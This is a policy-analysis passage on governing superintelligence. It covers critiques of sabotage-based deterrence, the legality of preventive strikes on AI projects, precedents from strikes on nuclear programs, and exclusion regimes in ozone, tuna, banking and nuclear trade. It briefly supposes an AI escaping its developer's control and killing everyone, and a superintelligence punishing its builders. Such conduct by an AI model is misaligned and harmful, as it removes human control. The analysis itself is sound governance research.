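Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually. If the United States approaches superintelligence in small steps, China may never see any single step as worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a clear enough line, and that a vague threat can deter too. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold.

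Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a laboratory could hand its research over to AI one task at a time, with no clear start to the recursion. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that rivals watching from outside could miss a real advance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and attack for no reason. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race for superintelligence dangerous, and that the inspections they propose would improve visibility. They are right that the danger exists without their plan. But if governments come to regard sabotage as a legitimate response to AI progress, they will probably act on more false alarms.

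Iskander Rehman and two colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, raise another objection. They note that a state loses about as much by halting its AI program as by having it sabotaged, so it may prefer to continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage is useful even if the threat of it does not deter. A determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers, which would slow it down, and its persistence would show others what it intended. This is a reasonable defense of a plan meant to gain some years, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence must never be built.

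The threat of retaliation could also deter attackers. In its 2018 nuclear policy, the United States suggested that it might answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney think China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance rather than nuclear retaliation. They add that sabotage might fail, because an owner can rebuild a data center or continue training elsewhere. Governments also currently regard AI training as legitimate and missile strikes on data centers as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these attitudes to change as the danger becomes clearer, and say that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

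MIRI's David Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections have it taking months or years. If Abecassis is right, rivals would have to act well before the recursion began, when they had the least evidence.

Some critics would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, as earlier planners did with nuclear forces. This conflicts with MAIM, under which states should not protect their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

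Which approach is better depends on what people fear. A resilient country has less reason to fear that a rival will dominate it. Wildeford and Delaney list several reasons why the first state to build superintelligence might not dominate anyway. Others might be only months behind or might steal the model, and their nuclear weapons might still work. None of this helps if a refusing actor loses control of an AI that then kills everyone, so people who mainly fear loss of control still need a way to stop the project.

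### Self-defense before an attack

Article XII claims that Protective Actions are self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. The Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorize force, and under Article 51 a state may defend itself or an ally "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

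Governments that want to use force before they are attacked usually cite the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it toward the falls. At least one American died. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He wrote that the response also had to be reasonable and not excessive.

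Lawyers distinguish *pre-emptive* force, against an attack that is about to happen, from *preventive* force, against a danger that might develop later. Many accept pre-emptive force if it meets Webster's conditions, although others read Article 51 as requiring an actual attack. Very few accept preventive force. In 2004, an expert panel advising the UN Secretary-General took the majority position and said that a state with good evidence of a more distant threat should take the matter to the Security Council.

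Most of what Article XII permits is preventive, although it uses the word "pre-emptive". It applies when someone is already working toward superintelligence or is about to start, whereas Webster's test requires the attack itself to be imminent. A project that takes three years would meet Article XII's test on its first day but wouldn't meet Webster's until near the end.

The coalition's best legal argument is that a threat should count as imminent when states have their last good chance to stop it. In 2012 the British lawyer Daniel Bethlehem proposed judging imminence partly by the scale of the likely harm and whether there will be another opportunity to prevent it. This suits AI because others can stop a training run but may be unable to recall a finished model after people have copied it. But Bethlehem was writing about armed attacks by groups such as terrorists. A company that recklessly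 builds a dangerous AI does not intend to attack anyone, so courts would have to extend self-defense to cover an accident that has not happened yet.

A plea of necessity would probably not excuse an airstrike either. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state may sometimes break a rule, for example one in a trade agreement, to escape a grave and imminent peril, but it may never break a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression.

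The parties cannot solve this by agreeing among themselves that Protective Actions are not aggression. Their duties under the Charter override their other treaties, and a non-party has not accepted the agreement. A non-party that the coalition bombed without the Security Council's authorization could therefore say that it was the victim of an armed attack, and that it and its allies had the right to fight back. Threats raise the same problem, because the International Court of Justice held in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that threatening force is illegal whenever using it would be.

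In the same opinion, the Court could not decide whether using even nuclear weapons would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. A government that believed everyone was about to die would probably act without waiting for a clearer answer. But others would then have to rely on that government's own judgment of the danger, which Webster's conditions exist mainly to prevent.

### What happened when states bombed nuclear programs

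The closest precedents are attacks on suspected nuclear weapons programs. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq, unlike Israel, was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel claimed self-defense, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress.

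The Norwegian political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor had mixed effects. Before the strike, Iraq had been moving toward the ability to build a bomb but had no organized weapons program. Afterward, Saddam Hussein secretly started one with far more money and staff, although losing the reactor forced his scientists onto a slower technical route. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the program until inspectors uncovered and dismantled it after the 1991 Gulf War.

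They later made the opposite mistake. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing weapons inspections, and invaded in 2003 partly because they believed it was rebuilding its nuclear program. American investigators then found that the program had ended in 1991. Any coalition that acts on "credible evidence" about a secretive state could make either error.

Syria, also a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, is a better case for prevention. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's eastern desert that it believed was a reactor built with North Korean help. President George W. Bush had declined to bomb the site, because American intelligence was confident that it was a reactor but much less confident that Syria had a weapons program. Syria cleared the ruins and denied that the building had been a reactor. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which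 inspects nuclear facilities for the treaty, concluded that it very likely had been, and that Syria had not declared it. The Security Council never condemned the strike, Syria did not retaliate, and nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt the reactor.

Iran, another party to the treaty, had a much larger program, and its opponents tried most of the steps in Article XII. The Security Council imposed sanctions, and the United States and Israel reportedly used a cyberweapon called Stuxnet that destroyed many of Iran's enrichment machines around 2010. A 2015 agreement limited the program in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left it in 2018 and Iran later exceeded the limits. On June 12, 2025, the Atomic Energy Agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States joined nine days later.

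The strikes badly damaged Iran's main enrichment plants. An early American intelligence assessment estimated a delay of only months, while the Pentagon said in July that it was up to two years. Neither estimate explained what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it had been unable to verify the stockpile since the attacks. The bombing therefore left outsiders knowing much less about the program, as the attack on Osirak had. Iran had also fired missiles at Israeli cities and at an American base in Qatar.

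All three targets were parties to the treaty that their programs allegedly threatened, and each time the state that struck first was not a party. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined, all acquired nuclear weapons without suffering a comparable attack. These cases are therefore better evidence of how states treat suspected cheats than of how a coalition would treat those who never joined. They also suggest that a strike works best on a small program that depends on one building and foreign help.

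An AI project could be easier or harder to stop than a nuclear one. A large data center is difficult to hide, and a coalition that controlled the chip supply could keep a refusing actor from replacing lost chips. But a trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy to another continent before an attack begins, so the coalition would have to use force early, when the evidence was weakest.

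The consent, social contract, exclusion and prevention views disagree on four questions that determine whether a coalition would need force at all. The first is whether exclusion works, because a coalition that can bring outsiders in with trade and technology has little reason to bomb them. The second is who pays to find and punish those who still refuse, since members may leave that to one another. The third is whether a few refusing actors could succeed anyway, with the chips they already have or with better algorithms. The fourth is whether the coalition could stop a great power that refuses without starting the kind of war it hoped to avoid.

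## Has exclusion brought outsiders in? Ozone, tuna, banking and nuclear supply

For decades, groups of governments have denied outsiders refrigerant chemicals, a market for tuna, easy access to foreign banks, and nuclear fuel. Many outsiders later joined or changed their laws, but that doesn't prove that exclusion was the reason, since some were offered money at the same time. Successful threats are also hard to study, because the coalition never has to carry them out.

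### Ozone: trade bans and a fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The main ones were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and electronics cleaning, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. These chemicals do the same damage wherever people release them, so a growing industry outside the treaty could have canceled out the parties' cuts.

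The rules on trade with non-parties are in UNEP's *Article 4*, the treaty text published by the UN Environment Programme. They cover four kinds of trade:

- **The chemicals.** Parties had to stop importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties in 1990, and stop exporting to them in 1993.
- **Products containing them.** Parties were to draw up a list of products, which came to include refrigerators and car air conditioners, and stop importing those from non-parties.
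- **Products made with them.** Parties were to study whether they could also restrict goods such as electronics, which factories cleaned with CFCs.
- **Technology.** Parties were to discourage exports of technology for making or using the chemicals, and stop subsidizing such exports.

A non-party could avoid the trade bans by obeying the treaty's limits and submitting data to prove it, if a meeting of the parties agreed. The bans therefore penalized countries for continuing to use the chemicals, not for declining to sign. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated Article 4 for the United States, explains the exemption in an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections. World trade rules forbade discrimination between countries "where the same conditions prevail", so the parties could not penalize a country that was taking equivalent action. He recalls that only Colombia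 used the exemption.

Few developing countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first. According to DeSombre's *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (2000), Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them to join before the parties negotiated the London amendments of 1990. Membership then grew quickly. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) counted 163 parties and only 24 non-parties, none of which made or used much of the controlled chemicals. Every country had joined by 2009, when East Timor ratified the treaty.

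South Korea, which joined the treaty in 1992, is the best evidence that the trade bans mattered. It made 36 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52 percent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. Its first estimates of the cost of switching were also much higher than the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the treaty threatened its access to American and European buyers.

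The parties never restricted electronics. They dropped the idea after their experts advised in 1993 that traces of CFCs in finished goods would be too expensive or impossible to detect. If the threat to restrict electronics did persuade Korea, it worked because Korea had to decide before anyone knew whether the parties could carry it out. The OECD lists other reasons for joining, including technical help, ten extra years for developing countries to comply, and signs that multinational companies were abandoning CFCs anyway.

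The bans threatened China and India much less, because both could make their own CFCs and had huge domestic markets. DeSombre argues that they could even have formed a rival trading bloc with other outsiders. Both said they would join only if rich countries helped pay for the change. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying. It started with $160 million for three years, plus $80 million set aside for China and India. China joined the agreement in 1991 and India in 1992.

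The OECD concludes that the Fund brought in China and India, and that the trade bans then made joining the best choice for nearly everyone else. This fits the tipping-point model, with payments getting the coalition past the point where exclusion starts to work. But the OECD also says the two effects cannot be separated. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (de Anzizu, 2023) goes further and presents universal membership as a result of the trade bans. That leaves out the Fund, without which China and India had refused to join.

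The negotiators later disagreed about the purpose of the bans. Some thought it was mainly to get countries to join, while others thought it was to keep CFC factories from moving to non-parties and saw the growth in membership as a side effect. Reinstein's account includes both aims. He says the bans were a signal to countries like Korea that they would not profit by staying out, and he worried that refrigerators made with cheap CFCs would take over the American market. If the purpose was to stop factories from moving, the bans could have succeeded even if they brought in no new members. The OECD found very few documented cases of relocation, though wide membership had also left companies with few places to go.

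Cheap substitutes for CFCs might also explain why countries joined the treaty, but not why it exists. DeSombre points out that DuPont, the main American producer, stopped looking for substitutes at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when governments were already negotiating. Many early substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs. The treaty made research worthwhile by guaranteeing a worldwide market, and costs then fell faster than almost anyone had predicted. Some electronics firms saved money by changing how they cleaned circuit boards. Countries that joined in the mid-1990s therefore gave up less than they would have in 1987.

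One drawback of paying countries to join was that developing countries could legally increase their use of CFCs until 1999 and later have the Fund help pay for the phaseout. China's use of CFCs and halons nearly doubled between 1986 and 1994. China also asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others, but the Fund's committee refused. In 2000, DeSombre was unsure whether the large producers would ever stop, or how much money they would demand to do so. Developing countries did end nearly all legal CFC production by 2010, but scientists later traced a new rise in CFC emissions partly to eastern China.

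Smuggling was a problem too. The OECD reported an estimate of 20,000 tons of illegal trade a year in the 1990s, and in some American ports only narcotics smuggling was worth more. High American taxes on CFCs made smuggling profitable, and car owners who did not want to pay $200 to $800 to convert an air conditioner could have a garage refill it with illegal CFCs. Much of the supply apparently came from Russia, which was a party but had missed its deadline. Trade bans against non-parties could not stop this, so in 1997 the parties agreed to license all imports and exports of the chemicals.

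### Atlantic tuna: bans on flags and ships

The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) sets catch limits and closed seasons for its members. A ship on the high seas is governed mainly by the country where it is registered, its *flag state*. In the 1990s, owners who wanted to avoid the limits registered their ships in countries outside the commission, such as Belize, Honduras and Panama.

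ICCAT's members could refuse to buy fish from those countries, even though they could not make rules for them. From 1992, they began requiring documents that showed where imported bluefin tuna came from. In 1994 they adopted a plan to identify non-members whose ships were undermining the rules, ask them to stop, and ban imports of their bluefin if they didn't. ICCAT (1996) applied the plan to Belize and Honduras, after observers had seen their ships in the Mediterranean during the closed spawning season. Belize had not answered the commission's requests, and Honduras had answered but done nothing. A separate decision applied to Panama, but delayed the ban until 1998 to give the country time to change.

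The commission promised to lift each ban once the country's fishing practices matched its rules, whether or not the country joined. ICCAT's *History of actions taken by the Commission* (2025) gives the following dates, counted from the commission's decisions:

| Country | Under trade measures | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 1996–1999 | 1999 |
| Honduras | 1996–2002 | 2001 |
| Belize | 1996–2002 | 2005 |
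| St. Vincent and the Grenadines | 2000–2001 | 2006 |
| Sierra Leone | 2002–2004 | 2008 |
| Bolivia | 2002–2011 | Not a member |

Only Panama and Honduras joined while the bans were in place. Belize, St. Vincent and Sierra Leone joined three to five years after their bans ended, so they did not join to get the bans lifted. Landlocked Bolivia became a "cooperating" non-member in 2013. Georgia and Cambodia also faced bans and never joined. The commission also penalized Equatorial Guinea in 1999, although it had been a member since 1987, so membership did not guarantee protection from penalties.

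The evidence that exclusion changed these countries' conduct is better than the evidence that it made them join. The commission had spent years asking Belize and Honduras to cooperate, with little effect. After the bans, Belize and St. Vincent began to control their ship registries, and the Honduran registry accepted new fishing ships only on a promise that they would not catch tuna, according to FAO, the UN's food agency. There was nothing like the Multilateral Fund to explain the change. DeSombre (2005), in *Fishing under Flags of Convenience*, likewise found that persuasion alone had little success in getting such countries to join fishing agreements.

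But ICCAT (1998) reported that a considerable number of ships had already switched from the Belizean, Honduran and Panamanian flags to others to avoid the bans. Registering elsewhere was easy, and in some countries owners could do it at a consulate without the fisheries authorities knowing. In 1999 the commission listed 345 problem ships, 61 of them registered in four of its own member countries.

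Masayuki Komatsu, a Japanese fisheries official, analyzed the list in *The Importance of Taking Cooperative Action Against Specific Fishing Vessels* (2000). He reported that the real owners were mostly Taiwanese and that more than half of the ships had been built in Japan. Japan had cut its own fleet by 300 ships in the early 1980s, but the owners sold the ships abroad instead of scrapping them. Japan also accounted for almost 90 percent of the world's sashimi market, and it bought about 40,000 tons of tuna from the listed ships in 1999, two years after the first bans took effect. Those bans covered only bluefin, so the ships could still sell other species.

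The commission then began to act against individual ships as well as countries. By 2004 the United States was refusing fish from ships the commission had listed for illegal fishing. According to the National Marine Fisheries Service's *Final Environmental Assessment, Final Regulatory Flexibility Analysis, and Regulatory Impact Review* (2004), it also refused fish from large ships missing from a list of authorized ones. The list of authorized ships works better against reflagging. An owner can escape a ban on Belizean fish by changing the ship's flag, but if buyers accept only authorized ships, a new flag doesn't help until the new flag state gets the ship onto the list. A coalition that denied AI chips only to certain countries could have the same trouble with companies that moved their operations, and could respond by approving individual buyers.

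### Banking: lists without a treaty

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Its roughly 40 members decide whom to admit, so most of the countries it judges could not join just by asking. The FATF wants outsiders to follow its rules, not necessarily to become members. *Soft Law, Hard Consequences* (Bello, 2026) notes that it has no treaty, no court and no legal authority to compel states.

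The FATF and its regional partners examine each country's laws and how well they work. A country with serious gaps that agrees to fix them goes on the "grey list". The worst cases go on the "black list", and the FATF may ask all countries to take countermeasures, such as limiting financial dealings with them. Most of the pressure comes from private banks. A bank that handles a payment from a listed country has to check it more carefully and risks a fine if it misses something, so it may charge more or stop doing business there.

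In June 2000 the FATF named 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, including Russia, Israel, Panama and the Cayman Islands, and it added eight more in 2001. All 23 had come off the list by October 2006. Ukraine reacted especially fast, amending its laws after the FATF called for countermeasures against it in December 2002. The FATF withdrew the call in February 2003. Such quick changes are good evidence that FATF pressure caused them, because governments rarely rewrite banking laws within weeks for other reasons. Some listed countries later joined the FATF, including Russia in 2003 and Israel in 2018.

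In a 2019 article on the later lists, the American political scientist Julia Morse found that listing significantly increased the number of countries with laws against financing terrorism, and that banks moved money away from listed countries. These laws were a good test because the FATF's standards describe what they should contain, so she could check when each country complied.

Estimates of the financial damage vary. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Countries with weak banking supervision often have other problems that scare off investors, so they used a machine-learning method to choose which differences between countries to control for, though it could have missed some.

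An earlier study by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) used records of payments between banks. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and there was little sign of an effect on trade. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. Together they make it fairly clear that listing harms the listed countries, but the size of the harm is still unclear.

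Changing the law is easier than enforcing it. Bello notes that for more than a decade no country earned the FATF's top rating for preventing people from hiding behind companies and trusts, although several earned it for their use of financial intelligence. If investigators cannot find out who really owns a company, they will struggle to trace powerful people's money. Bello argues that ordinary citizens and businesses suffer most when a country is listed, while politically connected elites can still move their money. She suspects that the gap reflects those elites' interests, in which case better laws and training may not close it.

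Her explanation is still a hypothesis, but the gap matters for other agreements. A government under pressure to restrict AI training could pass the required law within weeks and then fail to inspect its data centers. A coalition would have to judge that government by its inspections before restoring what it had withheld.

### Nuclear supply: late rules and an exemption

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to let international inspectors check their nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

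The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did little to exclude outsiders. A party could sell a reactor to a non-party as long as inspectors could monitor that reactor and its fuel. In this respect, non-parties had better terms than parties without nuclear weapons, which had to open all their nuclear activities to inspection. A non-party could buy a foreign reactor and still keep a secret weapons plant elsewhere.

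In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven supplier countries responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Its guidelines are not legally binding. At first they required inspections only of what its members sold. In 1992, 22 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, the members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that opened all their nuclear facilities to inspectors, with an exception for the five recognized nuclear powers. This closed most of the gap that had let countries outside the treaty buy nuclear supplies while keeping their other facilities closed to inspectors.

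South Korea is probably the clearest case in which withholding nuclear supplies brought a country into the treaty. In the early 1970s it was pursuing nuclear weapons and wanted Canadian and American power reactors. Canada and the United States used reactor sales and loans to press it to ratify, and it did so in April 1975. But South Korea also depended on American troops for its defense, so the threat went well beyond nuclear trade.

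South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. All three had faced restrictions on nuclear supplies, which made their programs slower and more expensive, but political changes explain the timing better. South Africa was ending apartheid and its war in Angola, and civilian governments had replaced military rule in Argentina and Brazil.

Exclusion failed with Israel, Pakistan and India. France had supplied Israel's reactor at Dimona before the treaty existed. Pakistan got around the suppliers' restrictions by using enrichment designs that the metallurgist A. Q. Khan brought home from his job in the Netherlands and buying many of the parts from European companies. India built its own reactors, but by the 2000s a uranium shortage meant they ran well below capacity.

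India then got much of what the suppliers had withheld, without joining the treaty. The United States wanted closer relations with India, and in September 2008 it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from the 1992 rule. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test weapons. It kept its arsenal and the other eight reactors outside inspection.

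Supporters of the exemption could say that it gave inspectors access to more of India's reactors than three decades of exclusion had. But the deal showed other governments that a country important enough to the suppliers might not have to join the treaty. Pakistan asked for the same treatment and did not get it. China kept selling Pakistan reactors anyway, saying that they were covered by a promise it had made before joining the suppliers' group in 2004.

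North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 after the Soviet Union promised it power reactors in return, but it never received them. In a 1994 deal, the United States and its allies promised North Korea two other reactors and fuel oil if it froze its plutonium program. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. It had its own uranium and had built a reactor based on a published British design, so suppliers had little left to withhold.

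These failures may make exclusion look weaker than it is. In a 2014 article, the political scientist Nicholas Miller argued that sanctions rarely stop a nuclear weapons program already under way, but that the threat of them has deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead anyway had the least to lose, so governments have mostly imposed sanctions on countries that were hard to sway. His argument is plausible, but it is difficult to show that fear of sanctions kept a country from starting a program, because many countries never wanted one.

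### Why the results differed

| | Withheld good | Who had to cooperate | Outsiders' alternatives | Harm from one holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | CFCs and export markets | The main producers and importers | Making CFCs at home | Small, unless the country was large |
| Tuna | Buyers for the catch | Mainly Japan | Moving ships to another flag | Moderate, since one flag could shelter many ships |
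| Banking | Easy payments and foreign capital | Banks in the main financial centers | Few for an open economy | Moderate, since criminals could move money there |
| Nuclear supply | Reactors, fuel and technology | Every capable supplier | Domestic production, theft or a willing seller | Possibly catastrophic |

Whether exclusion works depends on how the value of what a coalition withholds compares with what the outsider would have to give up. Belize could do without the fees it earned from fishing ships, but India's leaders thought nuclear weapons were essential to the country's security and standing, so they accepted decades of expensive electricity.

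Exclusion worked better where a few buyers or sellers controlled the trade. Japan bought most of the tuna, so it alone could make a ban work or fail. In nuclear trade, one willing seller was enough to undermine the others, and suppliers often had strategic reasons to sell. The FATF's members had less of this problem because banks had their own reasons to avoid listed countries, even when governments would have preferred to be lenient.

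The ozone treaty could work without the 24 countries still outside it in 1997, which had only 120 million people between them. Limits on training compute would have an advantage similar to the tuna commission's, because so few companies supply AI chips. But if MIRI's researchers are right about superintelligence, the limits would not work with even one holdout.

### Separating exclusion from payments

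The ideal test would compare four groups of similar outsiders. A coalition would exclude the first group, pay the second to join, use both methods on the third and leave the fourth alone. If the excluded group joined more often than the group left alone, the difference could be attributed to exclusion. The third group's results would show whether payments and exclusion work better together. No coalition will run this experiment, but some of the rules in these agreements create similar comparisons.

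The Multilateral Fund helps only developing countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person each year. A developing country just above that limit faced the same trade bans as one just below it, but could not get the money. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups joined the treaty before and after the parties created the Fund in 1990. If the countries below the limit sped up much more, the Fund was probably the reason. Those countries alone also got ten extra years to comply, but the treaty had offered that since 1987, so it would not explain the change. Few developing countries were above the limit, so the sample would be small.

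A later trade ban could help isolate the effect of exclusion. From January 1, 2004, the parties were to stop trading HCFCs, a milder group of chemicals, with countries that had not accepted the limits on them. The Fund had been operating for more than a decade by then. A rush to ratify the relevant amendments just before that date would suggest that exclusion was working, especially if the countries that depended on imported HCFCs ratified first. Researchers would have to check that the Fund's terms had not changed at the same time.

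In the round of assessments that began in the mid-2000s, the FATF also used a cutoff, generally considering a country for listing if it did badly on at least 10 of 16 important standards. Countries that did badly on nine were probably much like those that did badly on ten, so a difference in how quickly the two groups changed their laws would be good evidence that the threat of listing mattered.

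The evidence from China and India is less clear. They stayed out of the ozone treaty while it relied only on trade bans and extra time to comply, then joined within two years of the agreement to create the Fund. This suggests that they would not have joined without payments. But the ban on exporting CFCs to non-parties did not begin until 1993, after both had joined, so nobody knows whether the full set of trade bans would eventually have brought them in without the money.

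## Who pays to detect and punish outsiders?

Japan could have made the Atlantic tuna bans much more effective by refusing fish from every ship that evaded the rules. But its buyers would have lost the fish, while every country that fished for tuna would have benefited. Any coalition has this problem, because someone has to watch the outsiders and someone has to give up trade or money to punish them. How much the members must spend depends partly on how likely detection must be to deter an outsider.

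### How likely detection must be

Suppose a refusing actor gains 10 from the forbidden activity and keeps that gain even if the coalition catches it, but suffers a penalty of 40 if caught. If the chance of detection is d, its expected gain is 10 − 40d, so the threat deters it when d is above 10/40, or 0.25. For any gain G and penalty S, the chance of detection must be above G/S. A coalition with few inspectors can compensate with heavier penalties. If the penalty were 80, any chance of detection above one in eight would deter the actor.

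The calculation changes if success would put the actor beyond punishment, as a government might expect of superintelligence. Suppose the prize V is worth 100, and an actor detected in time loses the prize and also suffers the penalty S of 40. If d is the chance of detection in time, the actor now expects (1 − d)V − dS, which is negative only when d is above V/(V + S), or about 0.71. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to 0.56. If the prize is worth 1,000, the threshold is 0.96, and doubling the penalty lowers it only to 0.93. When the prize is very large, the coalition has to rely on finding the project, since threatening harsher punishment gains it little.

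Slowing the project gives the coalition more time to find it. If the project takes three years and the coalition has an independent 34 percent chance of detecting it each year, the total chance of detection is about 71 percent. An export ban that forces a refusing actor to work with fewer chips can therefore make threats more effective, even if it does not stop the project.

Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests a public agreement that anyone who gains by breaking the rules on AI should lose more than they gained. He argues that a superintelligence with roughly human values would know about this agreement and might refuse to reward the people who built it through treachery, or might punish them. This would cost the coalition almost nothing. But it would not deter a developer who expected to build an obedient machine, although Manheim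 thinks that developer would be foolish to trust such a machine. A state that never joined the agreement could also say that it had betrayed nobody.

### Why members leave the work to one another

A coalition may fail to impose a sanction even when the sanction's total benefit to members exceeds its cost. Suppose a sanction would prevent a loss of 6 for each of ten members and would cost 20 to carry out. Together they would gain 60, but no member would pay 20 alone to avoid losing 6.

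Four members could split the bill, paying 5 each. If one dropped out, the other three would have to pay 6.67 each and would give up, so none of the four could leave the bill to the others. But each of the ten members would rather be one of the six who pay nothing, and the outsider goes unpunished while they wait for volunteers. A levy of 2 on every member would be fairer, if the coalition could collect it.

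A member with more at stake may act alone. If the outsider threatened one member with a harm of 25, that member would pay the full 20 even if nobody helped. The American economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that small members of a group can exploit large ones in this way. In return, the large member can decide whom to punish and when to stop.

Governments have sometimes shared the cost. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States led the war to expel the Iraqi army, at a cost of about $61 billion. Other governments covered about $54 billion of this. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other Gulf states paid most of that share, and Japan and Germany paid much of the rest. The contributors were mainly rich countries that depended on Gulf oil or American protection, so the United States had a good deal of influence over them.

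A coalition can also charge the country it inspects, but it usually has to pay for monitoring outsiders itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that owns chemical weapons normally pays for inspectors to verify their destruction, but a non-party has not agreed to do so. Iraq paid for its own weapons inspections from the late 1990s, through a 0.8 percent deduction from its UN-supervised oil sales, but only because it had lost a war and the Security Council controlled its exports.

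### Gauthier's detection condition

Members can also punish cheats by refusing to deal with them. Such refusal is central to the work of David Gauthier, whose proviso limits how cooperators may treat outsiders. He compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* does whatever benefits him most given what others are doing, even if that means breaking an agreement. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, and acts like a straightforward maximizer towards everyone else.

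If everyone could tell cooperators from cheats, cheats would never get the chance to exploit cooperators. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, explains that the cooperator benefits from opportunities others offer her, while the cheat must expect to be left out. If nobody could tell the two apart, the cheat would do better. Gauthier thought real people can tell them apart some of the time, and he asked how good they must be at it for cooperators to do better than cheats.

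His condition is easiest to derive if the four possible outcomes are evenly spaced. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, mutual cooperation 2/3, no cooperation 1/3, and being the victim 0. Three probabilities matter:

- p is the chance that two cooperators who meet will recognize each other and cooperate.
- q is the chance that a cooperator who meets a cheat will fail to recognize him while he recognizes her, so that he exploits her.
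- r is the share of cooperators in the population.

Everyone starts from the 1/3 that they get without cooperating. A cooperator gains another 1/3 when she and another cooperator meet and recognize each other, which has probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a cheat exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. She therefore expects 1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3. A cheat gains another 2/3 when he exploits a cooperator, which has probability rq, so he expects 1/3 + 2rq/3.

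Let r be the share of the population that cooperates, p the chance that cooperators who meet recognize each other, and q the chance that a cooperator who meets a cheat falls victim to it. Cooperating is better when rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq, which simplifies to p/q > (r + 1)/r. So p must be more than three times q if half the population cooperates, more than eleven times q if only a tenth does, and more than twice q even if almost everyone does. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) gives the general version, in which the required ratio also rises with the profit from cheating.

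Gauthier concluded that people who want to benefit from cooperation should work at detecting insincerity. He also distinguished people who cooperate only on nearly fair terms from those who accept any deal that leaves them even slightly better off. Accepting any such deal invites bad offers, so he thought rational people would cooperate only on nearly fair terms. A state that refuses to join a treaty on poor terms may therefore be a reliable partner in a fairer one.

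Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, objects that the argument may apply only to a single rational actor entering a population of people who simply follow rules, because the calculation takes r, the share of cooperators, as given. If everyone is still deciding whether to cooperate, r depends on what they decide, and a group that expects few cooperators will end up with few. Governments setting up an agreement are still making that decision, so good detection may keep an existing coalition together without being enough to start one.

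### When detection costs money

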